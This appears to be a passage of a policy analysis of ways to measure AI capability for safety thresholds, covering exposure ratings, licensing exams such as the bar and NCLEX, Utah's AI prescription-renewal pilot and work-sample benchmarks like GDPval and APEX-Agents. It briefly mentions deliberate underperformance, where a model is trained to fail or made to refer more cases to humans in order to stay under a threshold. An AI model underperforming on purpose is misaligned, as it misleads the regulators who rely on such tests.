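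In the last row, "newly exposed" occupations are those that score above the median for digital work but not on Felten's index. Changing the cut-off as well as the rule widens the range to between 36 and 69. At the median, 33 occupations are on the list under every composite rule. The same study reworded its prompt for 100 tasks. The overall score barely changed (agreement of 0.918), but agreement on how much judgement and accountability a task requires was only 0.546. This low agreement matters because the need for judgement and accountability often determines whether AI can do a task alone or only help with it.

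### Do news reports measure capability?

A model that rates a task from its statement alone relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date and which nobody can inspect. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) argues that policymakers should not accept such ratings. It reports that raising the model's randomness setting from 0 to 1 changed the labels of more than 20% of tasks. The paper proposes giving the model dated passages from news reports and research abstracts, facts about the occupation's working conditions, and instructions for reasoning through the task. With this material, the same increase changed fewer than 1.6% of labels.

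Five annotators also reviewed 200 tasks on which the two methods disagreed. A majority preferred the label based on evidence in 70.1% of cases. But the annotators were authors and members of their research group, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Nobody tried the tasks with an AI system, so the annotators' preferences cannot establish which label was right.

A strong argument for dated evidence is that a critic can read the passage behind a rating and object to it. But it is doubtful that the passages measure capability. The news comes from 47 English-language outlets, mostly reporting on business and technology, and the abstracts come from research on AI and employment. A report that a law firm has adopted an AI assistant may repeat the vendor's claims, and a trade may be missing from the news only because no journalist covers it. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge both problems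 and do not treat either source as proof that a system can perform a task.

Their second paper allows a partial test, because it compares ratings with and without the added material. The material cut the average score by a third, from 0.465 to 0.311. Good information about what AI can do should also have improved the ranking of tasks, but the ranking mostly didn't improve. With all seven models weighted equally, the probability that a task with recorded use of Anthropic's Claude ranked above one without fell slightly, from 0.813 to 0.797. The ratings also became a little worse at separating physical from non-physical work. They did match use better for whole occupations, though use reflects both ability and adoption. Because the comparison added or removed all the material at once, it cannot show whether the news and abstracts had any effect of their own.

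So the passages seem to reflect publicity at least as much as capability. They would be especially poor evidence about an unreleased model, since there is no coverage of it to retrieve. Dated results from tests of named systems would also provide the outside evidence needed, without depending on coverage.

### Ratings as a trigger

The most basic objection to a trigger based on ratings is that raters judge a general description, such as a chatbot that can browse the web and use office software, rather than a particular model. Two models that fit the description would get the same rating even if one were far more capable, but a safety obligation has to apply to specific models.

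The ratings' validity is weak in other ways. Rai argues that the indices of Felten and Eloundou largely relabel how cognitive a job is. If so, they measure the work more than they measure AI. Help short of automation does matter for misuse, but the rubric is defined for a worker who already knows the job. An AI system could halve a virologist's hours without enabling an amateur to do the virologist's work.

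Reliability is easier to improve than validity. A regulator could specify the rater, the prompt and the scoring rule, and any competent tester would then get nearly the same rating. But Dorsey and Oppler, two specialists in personnel research writing for the OECD, stress that consistent judgements are not necessarily valid. Establishing validity requires comparing the judgements with how AI systems perform the work. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* says it is impossible to know whether current estimates are correct, because there is no evidence yet to compare them with. That may be true of predictions about employment, but a tester can check a claim about ability by giving an AI system the task.

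Ratings could give lead time, since people can rate systems that do not exist yet, but the reversal since 2013 gives little reason to trust such forecasts. The best feature of ratings is that they can be audited. Mouchel and colleagues publish their prompts and use models that anyone can download, so outsiders can rerun the whole procedure, although doing so won't show whether the answers are true.

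A developer can game these ratings by arguing for a rater that gives low scores, though not by making its model underperform, because nobody tests the model. Among the seven models that Mouchel and colleagues used as raters, the most cautious gave an average score of 0.205 and the most generous 0.369, so the choice of rater alone could cut a score by more than 40%. Some of the likely raters are also made by companies that the obligation would bind.

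Ratings are more useful for deciding what to test. The raters in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* ruled out about 43% of tasks, mainly on physical grounds, which would leave a tester with about 10,000 tasks instead of nearly 18,000. But it is risky to drop a task because one model scored it zero. Of 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, the uncalibrated seven-model ratings classed 159 as unexposed, but all seven models gave a zero to only 46. A tester could therefore skip the tasks that every rater scores at zero, except for a random sample.

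Lund and colleagues report that raters disagree most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work, so testers would learn most from those occupations. To keep the number of tests manageable, Dorsey and Oppler suggest choosing one occupation from each broad group. With 16 groups and 160 exam questions per occupation, this would take 2,560 questions, instead of about 160,000 for all occupations. Dorsey and Oppler would include some occupations where automated systems are already common, so that researchers can compare the ratings with real performance.

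## Licensing exams and what a pass shows

Unlike a rating, an exam result records what one named AI system did. Exam results also seem directly relevant to jobs, because governments use them, along with other evidence, to decide who may work as a nurse, a doctor or a lawyer. But most of that other evidence is missing when the candidate is a language model.

### How examiners make an exam

Exam makers start with a practice analysis, a study of what people in the occupation do. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which runs the US nurses' exam (the NCLEX), regularly asks newly licensed nurses how often they do each activity on a long list and how important it is. The questions resemble those in O*NET's surveys, but they go to beginners, because the exam has to identify people who can safely start work. The National Conference of Bar Examiners surveyed 14,846 lawyers in 2019 while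 redesigning the American bar exam.

The answers feed into a blueprint, which gives each subject a share of the exam. The 2023 NCLEX plan gave 15 to 21% of the questions to the management of care and 13 to 19% to drugs and intravenous treatments. Practitioners write questions, known as items, to fill the blueprint. Examiners then try out new items on real candidates without counting the answers toward their scores. They tend to drop items that almost everybody gets right, or that strong candidates miss as often as weak ones, because such items do little to tell candidates apart.

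The last step is setting the cut score, the lowest passing score. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by three American research and professional associations, require the cut score to reflect the knowledge and skill needed for the occupation. Examiners may not adjust it to control how many people pass.

A common way to set the cut score is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is just good enough to deserve a licence. For each item, every panelist estimates the probability that this borderline candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a panelist's estimates is the score they expect the candidate to get, and the cut score is the average of these sums across panelists. Here is an invented example with three panelists and four items.

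| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 2.90 | 2.70 | 2.20 | 2.60 |

The cut score is 2.6 out of 4, or 65%. On an exam with 200 items of the same difficulty, a candidate would need 130 correct answers to pass. Judge A alone would have required 145 and judge C 110, mostly because they disagree about item 4. Real panels are larger, and the judges usually discuss their estimates and see how actual candidates did before they set the score.

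All three judges were imagining a person. A score of 65% suggests that a nursing graduate is ready for work because graduates who know that much can usually also do much that the exam doesn't test. The judges have no comparable picture of a borderline language model, so a score of 65% has no agreed meaning for one.

### From a score to a licence

Michael Kane, an educational measurement specialist who once directed research for the bar examiners, set out a way to check such reasoning in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). He treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. A validity argument is the reasoning from the score to the conclusion, and every step needs its own evidence.

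When a nurse passes the NCLEX, four steps lead from her answers to her licence. The first is scoring her answers, which is sound if the answer key is right and the examiners applied their rules properly. Generalisation is the inference from her score to the score she could expect on any other set of items from the same blueprint. Examiners support this step by using enough items and checking that different versions of the exam give consistent results. Extrapolation is the inference from her expected exam score to how well she would nurse. The final step is the decision to license her, which also depends on how bad it would be to license an unsafe nurse or turn away a safe one.

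Extrapolation is the hardest step to check. The *Standards* acknowledge that licensing bodies can rarely compare scores with later performance across all candidates, because those who fail don't get to practise. Licensing bodies therefore rely heavily on the practice analysis to show that the exam covers the right knowledge, and they add requirements of their own. An American doctor needs a medical degree, which includes supervised work with patients, and in most states at least one further year of supervised training in a hospital. Nursing students also treat patients under supervision. (Lawyers are the odd case, since most US states require a law degree but no supervised practice.)

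A human candidate also brings abilities that nobody thinks to examine. Anyone who can pass the NCLEX can remember what a patient said that morning, and will probably notice if the patient has misunderstood a question. Testing these abilities would do little to distinguish candidates, because they all share them. Trying out items on people therefore tends to select for what people find difficult. This is efficient for examining people, but it leaves out many things an AI system might fail at.

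### How well exams predict human performance

Doctors with higher licensing exam scores tend to have better patient outcomes. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) compared deaths in 60,958 hospital stays for heart attacks and heart failure in Pennsylvania with the doctors' scores on a knowledge test in the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). After adjusting for severity of illness and for differences between doctors and hospitals, it found that mortality was about 4% lower for each additional 20 points, roughly one standard deviation. That is a relative change, so a death rate of 5% would fall to 4.8%. In 2024, Norcini and colleagues studied almost 200,000 stays, this time including doctors who had trained in the United States, and found that the odds of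 death in hospital were about 5.5% lower for each standard deviation increase in score.

Every doctor in these studies had passed the exam. The results show that scores are related to the quality of care, but not that the passing score is set at the right level.

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) examined how exam scores and supervisors' ratings related to patient outcomes for 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors, using 455,120 hospital stays by older patients. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of training had no clear relationship with deaths. The exam leads to a specialist certificate rather than a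 licence, and several of the researchers worked for the board that sets it. Still, the result suggests that watching people work is not always more informative than testing them.

The evidence for the bar exam is weaker. In *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021), Kyle Rozema studied the effects of four states' decisions in the 1980s to stop licensing graduates of local law schools without an exam. During the first ten years of their careers, lawyers who had skipped the exam faced public discipline at about the same rate as those who had passed it, and small differences appeared only later. But discipline is a crude measure of competence, since a lawyer can do mediocre work for decades without being disciplined.

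In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reworked decades of studies across occupations that compared selection methods with later job performance, mostly as rated by supervisors. Earlier summaries had often over-corrected for employers seeing the job performance only of people they hire. In the new estimates, job knowledge tests correlate with performance at 0.40 and work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, at 0.33. In an influential 1998 summary, work samples had the higher correlation, at 0.54 against 0.48 for job knowledge tests.

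Neither correlation is high. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.40 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates is also the better worker about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for a correlation of 0.33.

Research on hiring gives no reason to prefer work samples to exams for people. If work samples are better for AI, it is because an AI system can know more than any of the human candidates in these studies and still lack something they all had. The candidates had mostly had similar schooling and could all hold a conversation. Among such people, those who know more tend to do the job better, but that correlation can't reveal what an AI system lacks.

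### GPT-4 and the bar

The best-known exam result for AI is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, enough to pass in every state that used that version of the exam. OpenAI put the score at around the 90th percentile of test takers, up from around the 10th for the previous model.

Eric Martínez (2024) examined GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. The percentile appeared to be based on a comparison with candidates who sat the exam in Illinois in February, and many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July. The same score ranks lower against other groups.

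| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays alone |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | No estimate |
| July candidates | Below the 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last row comes closest to comparing GPT-4 with working lawyers, and it shows GPT-4 doing worst on the part of the exam that most resembles their work. Martínez also doubted the essay scores because the grading had not followed the bar examiners' official procedure, which is a problem at Kane's scoring step. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result but found that the prompt made a significant difference, so elicitation matters even on an exam with fixed answers.

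Even so, GPT-4 passed. It would have met a capability threshold defined as "passes the bar exam" in March 2023, when it could not do most of a junior lawyer's job.

Scores have since come close to the maximum. On MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of the USMLE, Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% in December 2022, slightly above the roughly 60% needed to pass the real exam. *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (2025) reports 95.8% for GPT-5. Scores on finance exams have risen similarly. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested several models on mock papers for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification, and the best scored 97.6% at the first of its three levels. People who pass all three levels still need 4,000 hours of relevant work before they can call themselves chartered.

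When scores are this close to the maximum, an exam can't distinguish between two leading models, even if one is much more capable. It can't provide a warning either, because the models passed it long ago.

### Where the argument breaks for AI

Researchers in medicine have made the most sustained case against using exams to judge AI. Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer make that case in a 2025 article, *It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark*. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) want developers to show that a medical benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, as psychologists do with their tests. They compared popular benchmarks with real clinical data and found large gaps. A review by Bedi and colleagues found that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in health care used data from real patients.

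The objections are clearer when matched to Kane's steps. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested generalisation by replacing the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A model that had worked out the medicine should still have answered correctly, but the accuracy of all six models fell, by between 9 and 38 percentage points. People would probably find the altered questions harder too, so part of the drop may not be specific to AI. The fall was smallest for a model trained to reason at length, and newer models may well do better.

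*Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, found less support for extrapolation. Participants read about a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, then had to name conditions that might explain it and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

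When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with under 44.2% for people using them. On both measures, people with chatbots did no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details and didn't always follow a model's correct suggestions. The researchers also replaced the participants with a second language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, so testing with them alone would have missed much of the problem.

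Exam questions hide this weakness because they supply information that a doctor would normally have to get by interviewing the patient. Each question gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results, with little that is irrelevant and nothing essential missing. The USMLE used to include a day of examining actors who played patients, but the organisations that run it suspended that part in 2020 and dropped it the next year. Human candidates still get that practice in medical school.

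The models in the trial date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for what a user has left out. The trial also covers only one kind of use. An exam score might be a better guide to how an AI agent performs when it works alone from complete files, without a confused user. But several capability thresholds concern the help a model could give an amateur, and for those the relevant result is what the amateur achieves with the model.

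### What exams are still good for

Failing a licensing exam can be more informative than passing one. If a system can't answer the questions that a newly licensed nurse answers, it probably can't do the parts of nursing that depend on that knowledge. A regulator could therefore use an exam to decide which models need more expensive tests. The leading models would all need them, but many small or specialised ones would not.

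A fail is evidence of inability only if elicitation was thorough and the developer had not trained the model to do badly. Even then, it doesn't rule out dangerous ability in a narrow field, since a model trained only on virology would also fail the NCLEX.

The cut score would probably have to be lower too, because a regulator looking for dangerous ability mainly wants to avoid missing a capable system, while a licensing body mainly wants to avoid passing an incompetent person. In Kane's terms, errors at the decision step have different consequences.

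Exams also have an institutional advantage over most AI benchmarks. Licensing bodies publish their blueprints and explain how they set the pass mark, so outsiders can challenge both. They keep their questions secret and adjust scores for small differences in difficulty between versions, so that a pass means the same thing from year to year. MedQA's questions have been on the internet for years, and a model may have been trained on them. A licensing body could give a model a fresh version of an exam that no developer had seen. It would have to run the model on computers outside the developer's control or retire the questions afterwards.

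This would produce a reliable, auditable test that is fairly hard to cheat on by memorising answers. It would not support extrapolation, the weakest part of the argument for AI.

### Utah asks for supervised practice

Utah has tried to gather some of the missing evidence for one small medical task. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic to renew a prescription, a decision that state law reserves for licensed professionals. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, suspends enforcement of that rule for 12 months while doctors check the system's work.

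The system confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label and checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and the agreement restricts it to about 190 common medicines.

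Supervision loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure the system has to reach.

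The state has tightened the rule for leaving the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. If doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. Under the old rule, a group might have contributed only 20 of the 250, and with no serious error in 20 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

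Results from the first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations. The system passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought this overcautious in 31% of them. At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for about 72 of every 100 requests, and neither doctor would approve about two of those on the information available.

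The figures are encouraging, but the review method biased the 97% upward. A second doctor looked only at the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send a sample of the approved renewals to a second doctor. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might have no way of knowing. This is the weakness Bean and colleagues found, and it can't be detected from agreement rates. Access to patients' existing records would help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make it a condition of the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists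 better record requirements and outside validation of the data among the improvements to the pilot. The slides also note that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another, which is the right baseline for comparison.

The office's update after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no reports of serious incidents. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

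Many doctors remained unconvinced. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it was under way. The state refused the next day. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to the later move to independent use, arguing that agreement with reviewers does not by itself establish that the tool is safe to use that way. That seems right, because a rare but fatal interaction between two drugs could be absent from the first 250 cases and still occur in the first 10,000.

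Utah's newer pilots have firmer rules. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes one in which Nolla Health's system may diagnose mild acne and issue first prescriptions for creams and gels. To move beyond full advance review, such a system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and it must never have missed a condition that should have stopped it. A severe adverse event returns it to full review. Human licensing has no exact counterpart to that last rule, but it makes sense for software that can repeat the same mistake with every patient.

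The slides to the medical board suggest a permanent version of this arrangement, in which an AI system would complete a "digital residency" under state monitoring before it could practise. Some critics also like the idea. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, says in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

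Supervised practice is harder to credit to an AI product than to a doctor who has finished a residency, because a company can replace the model behind its product overnight. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that once a tool is in use, its vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it faced at the start. A record of supervised practice would therefore have to belong to a particular version, and a regulator would need a rule for how much change requires a new record.

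Supervised practice would be difficult to use as a trigger for safety obligations. Doctronic wants to show that its system is good, because a good record earns it more freedom, but a developer facing a capability threshold would want a low score and could get one by making its system refer more cases to a human. The evidence also takes months to collect and comes from a system already in public use. That is acceptable for blood pressure tablets, where a doctor can catch a mistake at the next visit, but it would leave little or no lead time for safety obligations.

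## Tests built from occupational tasks

In a work sample, an accountant prepares finished accounts from a client's files instead of answering exam questions about, for example, how to treat a certain cost. Since 2025, several groups have built large sets of work samples for AI, often using O*NET as a guide to what people do in their jobs.

### How GDPval turns jobs into tests

OpenAI released the best-known set, *GDPval*, in September 2025. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, up to a limit of five. GPT-4o labelled every O*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, and the researchers weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if digital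 tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight.

The selection produced 44 occupations, from lawyers to concierges, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Registered nurses are included because the filter allows up to 40% of an occupation's work to be of other kinds. But the tests leave out physical work, so a score for nurses covers the documents they produce but not their bedside work.

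Professionals wrote the 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. They needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and had an average of 14 years. Each task consists of a request, usually with files attached, and a finished product called the deliverable, both based on real work. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into an illustrated guide to handling reservations. Half the tasks take a professional four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours. Experts reviewed every task at least three times. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and used these for the results it reported at launch.

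The graders work in the same occupation as the task's author. They read the request and the files, then rank two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. For the launch, each model did every task three times and three graders judged each result, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because style could reveal the source, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

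Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If one deliverable in each pair is better and graders make mistakes independently, each grader picks the better one about 82% of the time, ignoring ties. OpenAI also trained a model to imitate the experts, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, close to the human figure. But a single automated grader may repeat the same mistake across all the work it marks, while the mistakes of many human graders partly cancel out. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

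### What "wins or ties" means

When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with graders rating its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. A later conference poster, also titled *GDPval*, put the best score at about 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gave scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

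GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% means that graders thought its document was at least as good as one professional's document in that share of comparisons. It does not measure the share of jobs, or of tasks within a job, that the model could do. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model that was only equal to the professionals would score above 50%. If graders called 20% of pairs ties and split the rest evenly, for example, it would score 60%. The poster's "parity line" of 50% is therefore somewhat too low.

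GDPval's prompts supply information that people at work often have to find for themselves. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out guidance such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also excludes work that requires extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, specialised company software or communication with other people. Grading ends once the expert has compared the documents, so nobody asks for changes or acts on any advice in them.

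An average can also hide rare, serious errors. Patwardhan and colleagues had further experts rate the severity of GPT-5's failures in the deliverables that had lost to a professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so a company that used 1,000 of its deliverables without reading them could expect up to about 18 catastrophic ones. The headline score does not reflect this severity, because a catastrophic loss counts the same as a narrow one. The experts did not rate the professionals' work for severity, so it is unclear how much more often GPT-5 made such errors than the professionals did.

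Checking AI work and redoing what fails uses up most of the time AI saves. GPT-5 produced a deliverable about 90 times faster than a professional, who took 404 minutes on average, but an expert needed 109 minutes to assess it. If the expert rejects 61% of deliverables and redoes the work, the expected total is about 360 minutes (5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), only 1.12 times faster than the professional working alone. A job-based definition that includes speed or cost has to specify whether checking and rework count.

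### Gradual progress and the missing line

GDPval tests 44 occupations in some depth. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, covers far more occupations with much simpler tests. The researchers used GPT-4 to select the O*NET tasks on which a language model could save workers at least 10% of their time. They then collected up to two written examples of each task and kept those that experienced workers judged realistic. For each example, five of the 41 models tested wrote an answer of no more than 700 words. The July 2026 version of the study has 6,648 tasks and over 60,000 evaluations.

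Workers with relevant experience rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. The study counts a 7 or higher as a success, meaning that the manager could use the answer without edits. An 8 means the answer matches the quality of an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

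The title refers to two ways in which AI might improve. With crashing waves, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, and each new model suddenly masters tasks that were just out of reach for the last one. With a rising tide, length matters much less and new models get better at short and long tasks together. To find out which is happening, Mertens and colleagues fitted the following curve, where p is the probability of success and T is the time a person needs for the task:

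log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log₁₀(T)

The slope β was −0.27, so a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length would succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. In METR's earlier tests, which were mostly research and software tasks, the slope was −1.08, and the same increase in length would cut success from 60% to 34%. Newer models raised the success curve by a similar amount at every task length, a pattern Mertens and colleagues liken to a rising tide. On tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, the best models improved from about 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

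The finding may not carry over to the work that worries regulators most. Tasks in computer and mathematical occupations took people 20 hours on average, but answers were limited to 700 words, which can hardly replace that much programming. Most answers were well under the limit, so Mertens and colleagues doubt that it mattered much. But workers may have judged the long tasks as short written exercises, which would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues think their results more likely differ from METR's because METR's tasks have more clear-cut answers. If so, ability at hacking or AI research, where a program either works or doesn't, could still improve abruptly.

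For most office work, though, success rates rose gradually, by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, so a regulator could see well in advance that they were approaching a cut-off and prepare for it. But the data contain no natural place to set one. Raising a cut-off by five points would delay the obligation by six to eight months. Requiring the quality of an average worker instead of the bare minimum would delay it by about a year, because scores on that standard are about ten points lower.

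A cut-off based on task length is even more sensitive. By late 2025, the best models could do 1.5-hour tasks with 70% success, but only tasks of about five minutes with 80% success. The length of task they could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small gain in success corresponds to a large gain in length, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. If the trend in success rates continued, they would reach 88 to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

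### Working from a project's files

In both GDPval and the MIT study, the tester supplies the relevant material with the request. In *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), the system has to find it. Teams of professionals acted out 33 projects for five to ten days each, with one person playing the client. They produced emails, chats, spreadsheets and reports, about 166 files per project. An AI agent then gets one of 480 tasks, split equally between the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In one short example, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio by finding the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts. The average task would take a professional an estimated 1.8 hours.

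Each task has between one and ten criteria, such as a correct figure, and an AI model marks each one as met or not. These marks matched human labels 98.5% of the time. Agreement is much higher than among GDPval's graders because checking a ratio is easier than deciding which of two reports is better. But the criteria cover only the essentials, and 422 of the 480 tasks require a written message rather than a file, so the test is weak evidence of whether a client would be happy with the finished report.

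The score depends heavily on the rule for combining criteria and attempts. The figures below all describe Gemini 3 Flash, the best agent in January 2026, which had eight attempts at each task.

| What counts | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|
| Meeting every criterion on all eight attempts | 13.4% of tasks |
| Meeting every criterion on a single attempt | 24.0% of tasks |
| Meeting every criterion at least once in eight attempts | 36.7% of tasks |
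| Average share of criteria met | 39.5% |

The January leaderboard scored agents on single attempts. Mercor, the company behind the test, scores agents on its current leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, by the average share of criteria they meet across 240 tasks. The best scores are 95.3% for consulting, 86.9% for banking and 76.7% for law, all by versions of Gemini 4. These scores cannot be compared with January's 24%, because an agent that met three of four criteria on every task would score 75% under the new rule and zero under the old one.

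On Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, an outside version of the test that still requires every criterion to be met, Qwen4 Max scores highest at 59.1%, and the next model scores 47.1%. This suggests the best score has more than doubled within a year, although the set-ups may differ. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use, states that its own results on the test are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses maximum reasoning effort and newer tools.

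### Which kinds of work the tests reach

Job titles are a poor guide to what these tests cover, since a test named after lawyers may sample only a few of the things lawyers do. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) provides better terms for describing coverage. It sorts 12,464 O*NET task statements, from occupations that need at least a medium amount of preparation, into 18 activities that recur across jobs. The table groups these activities roughly by what the work produces.

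| Activities | Task statements | What a test ending in a document can show |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, design, creative production, appraisal, advising, investigation | 4,500 (36%) | Much of the work, if the evidence comes with the request |
| Administration, inspection, troubleshooting, record-keeping, carrying out procedures, fabrication | 5,504 (44%) | A plan or report, but seldom whether the system or record ends up correct |
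| Teaching, representing others, coordination, emergency response, rule enforcement | 2,274 (18%) | Preparation such as a lesson plan, but not dealing with people |
| Self-study | 186 (1.5%) | Almost nothing |

These figures count task statements without weighting them by time or employment, but they suggest that document tests are strongest on about a third of the work. Vidgen and colleagues found another gap. The 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers they surveyed spent only 47% of their time on core activities, and the rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. APEX-Agents draws its tasks from the core activities, so even a perfect score would cover work that takes up less than half of the working week.

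Hua and colleagues examined a GDPval task in which a federal grant manager has to create a tool for assessing the risk of applicants. They class this work as design. In practice, officials would then use the tool to inspect applications and would file the results, but the test ends once the document is written. The researchers do not consider this a fault, because OpenAI never claimed to test the later steps. However, they criticize the published marking scheme because none of its 54 points checks whether the tool works for every type of applicant, as the task requires.

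The same problem can be worse in automated tests. In Mercor's software benchmark, APEX-SWE, one task is to upload a file of users to a storage service. Hua and colleagues wrote a script that scrambled every email address, and it passed all six tests. They found that submissions with altered data could pass in 13 of the 25 public tasks of this kind.

For safety, the choice of occupations matters more than any of these gaps. GDPval selects occupations by total wages, which favours large ones. Its 44 occupations include pharmacists and software developers but no biologists, chemists or computer security specialists. GDPval may reasonably measure broad ability at office work, but a capability threshold for biological or cyber risk would need work samples from different jobs.

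### Who sets the test and who marks it

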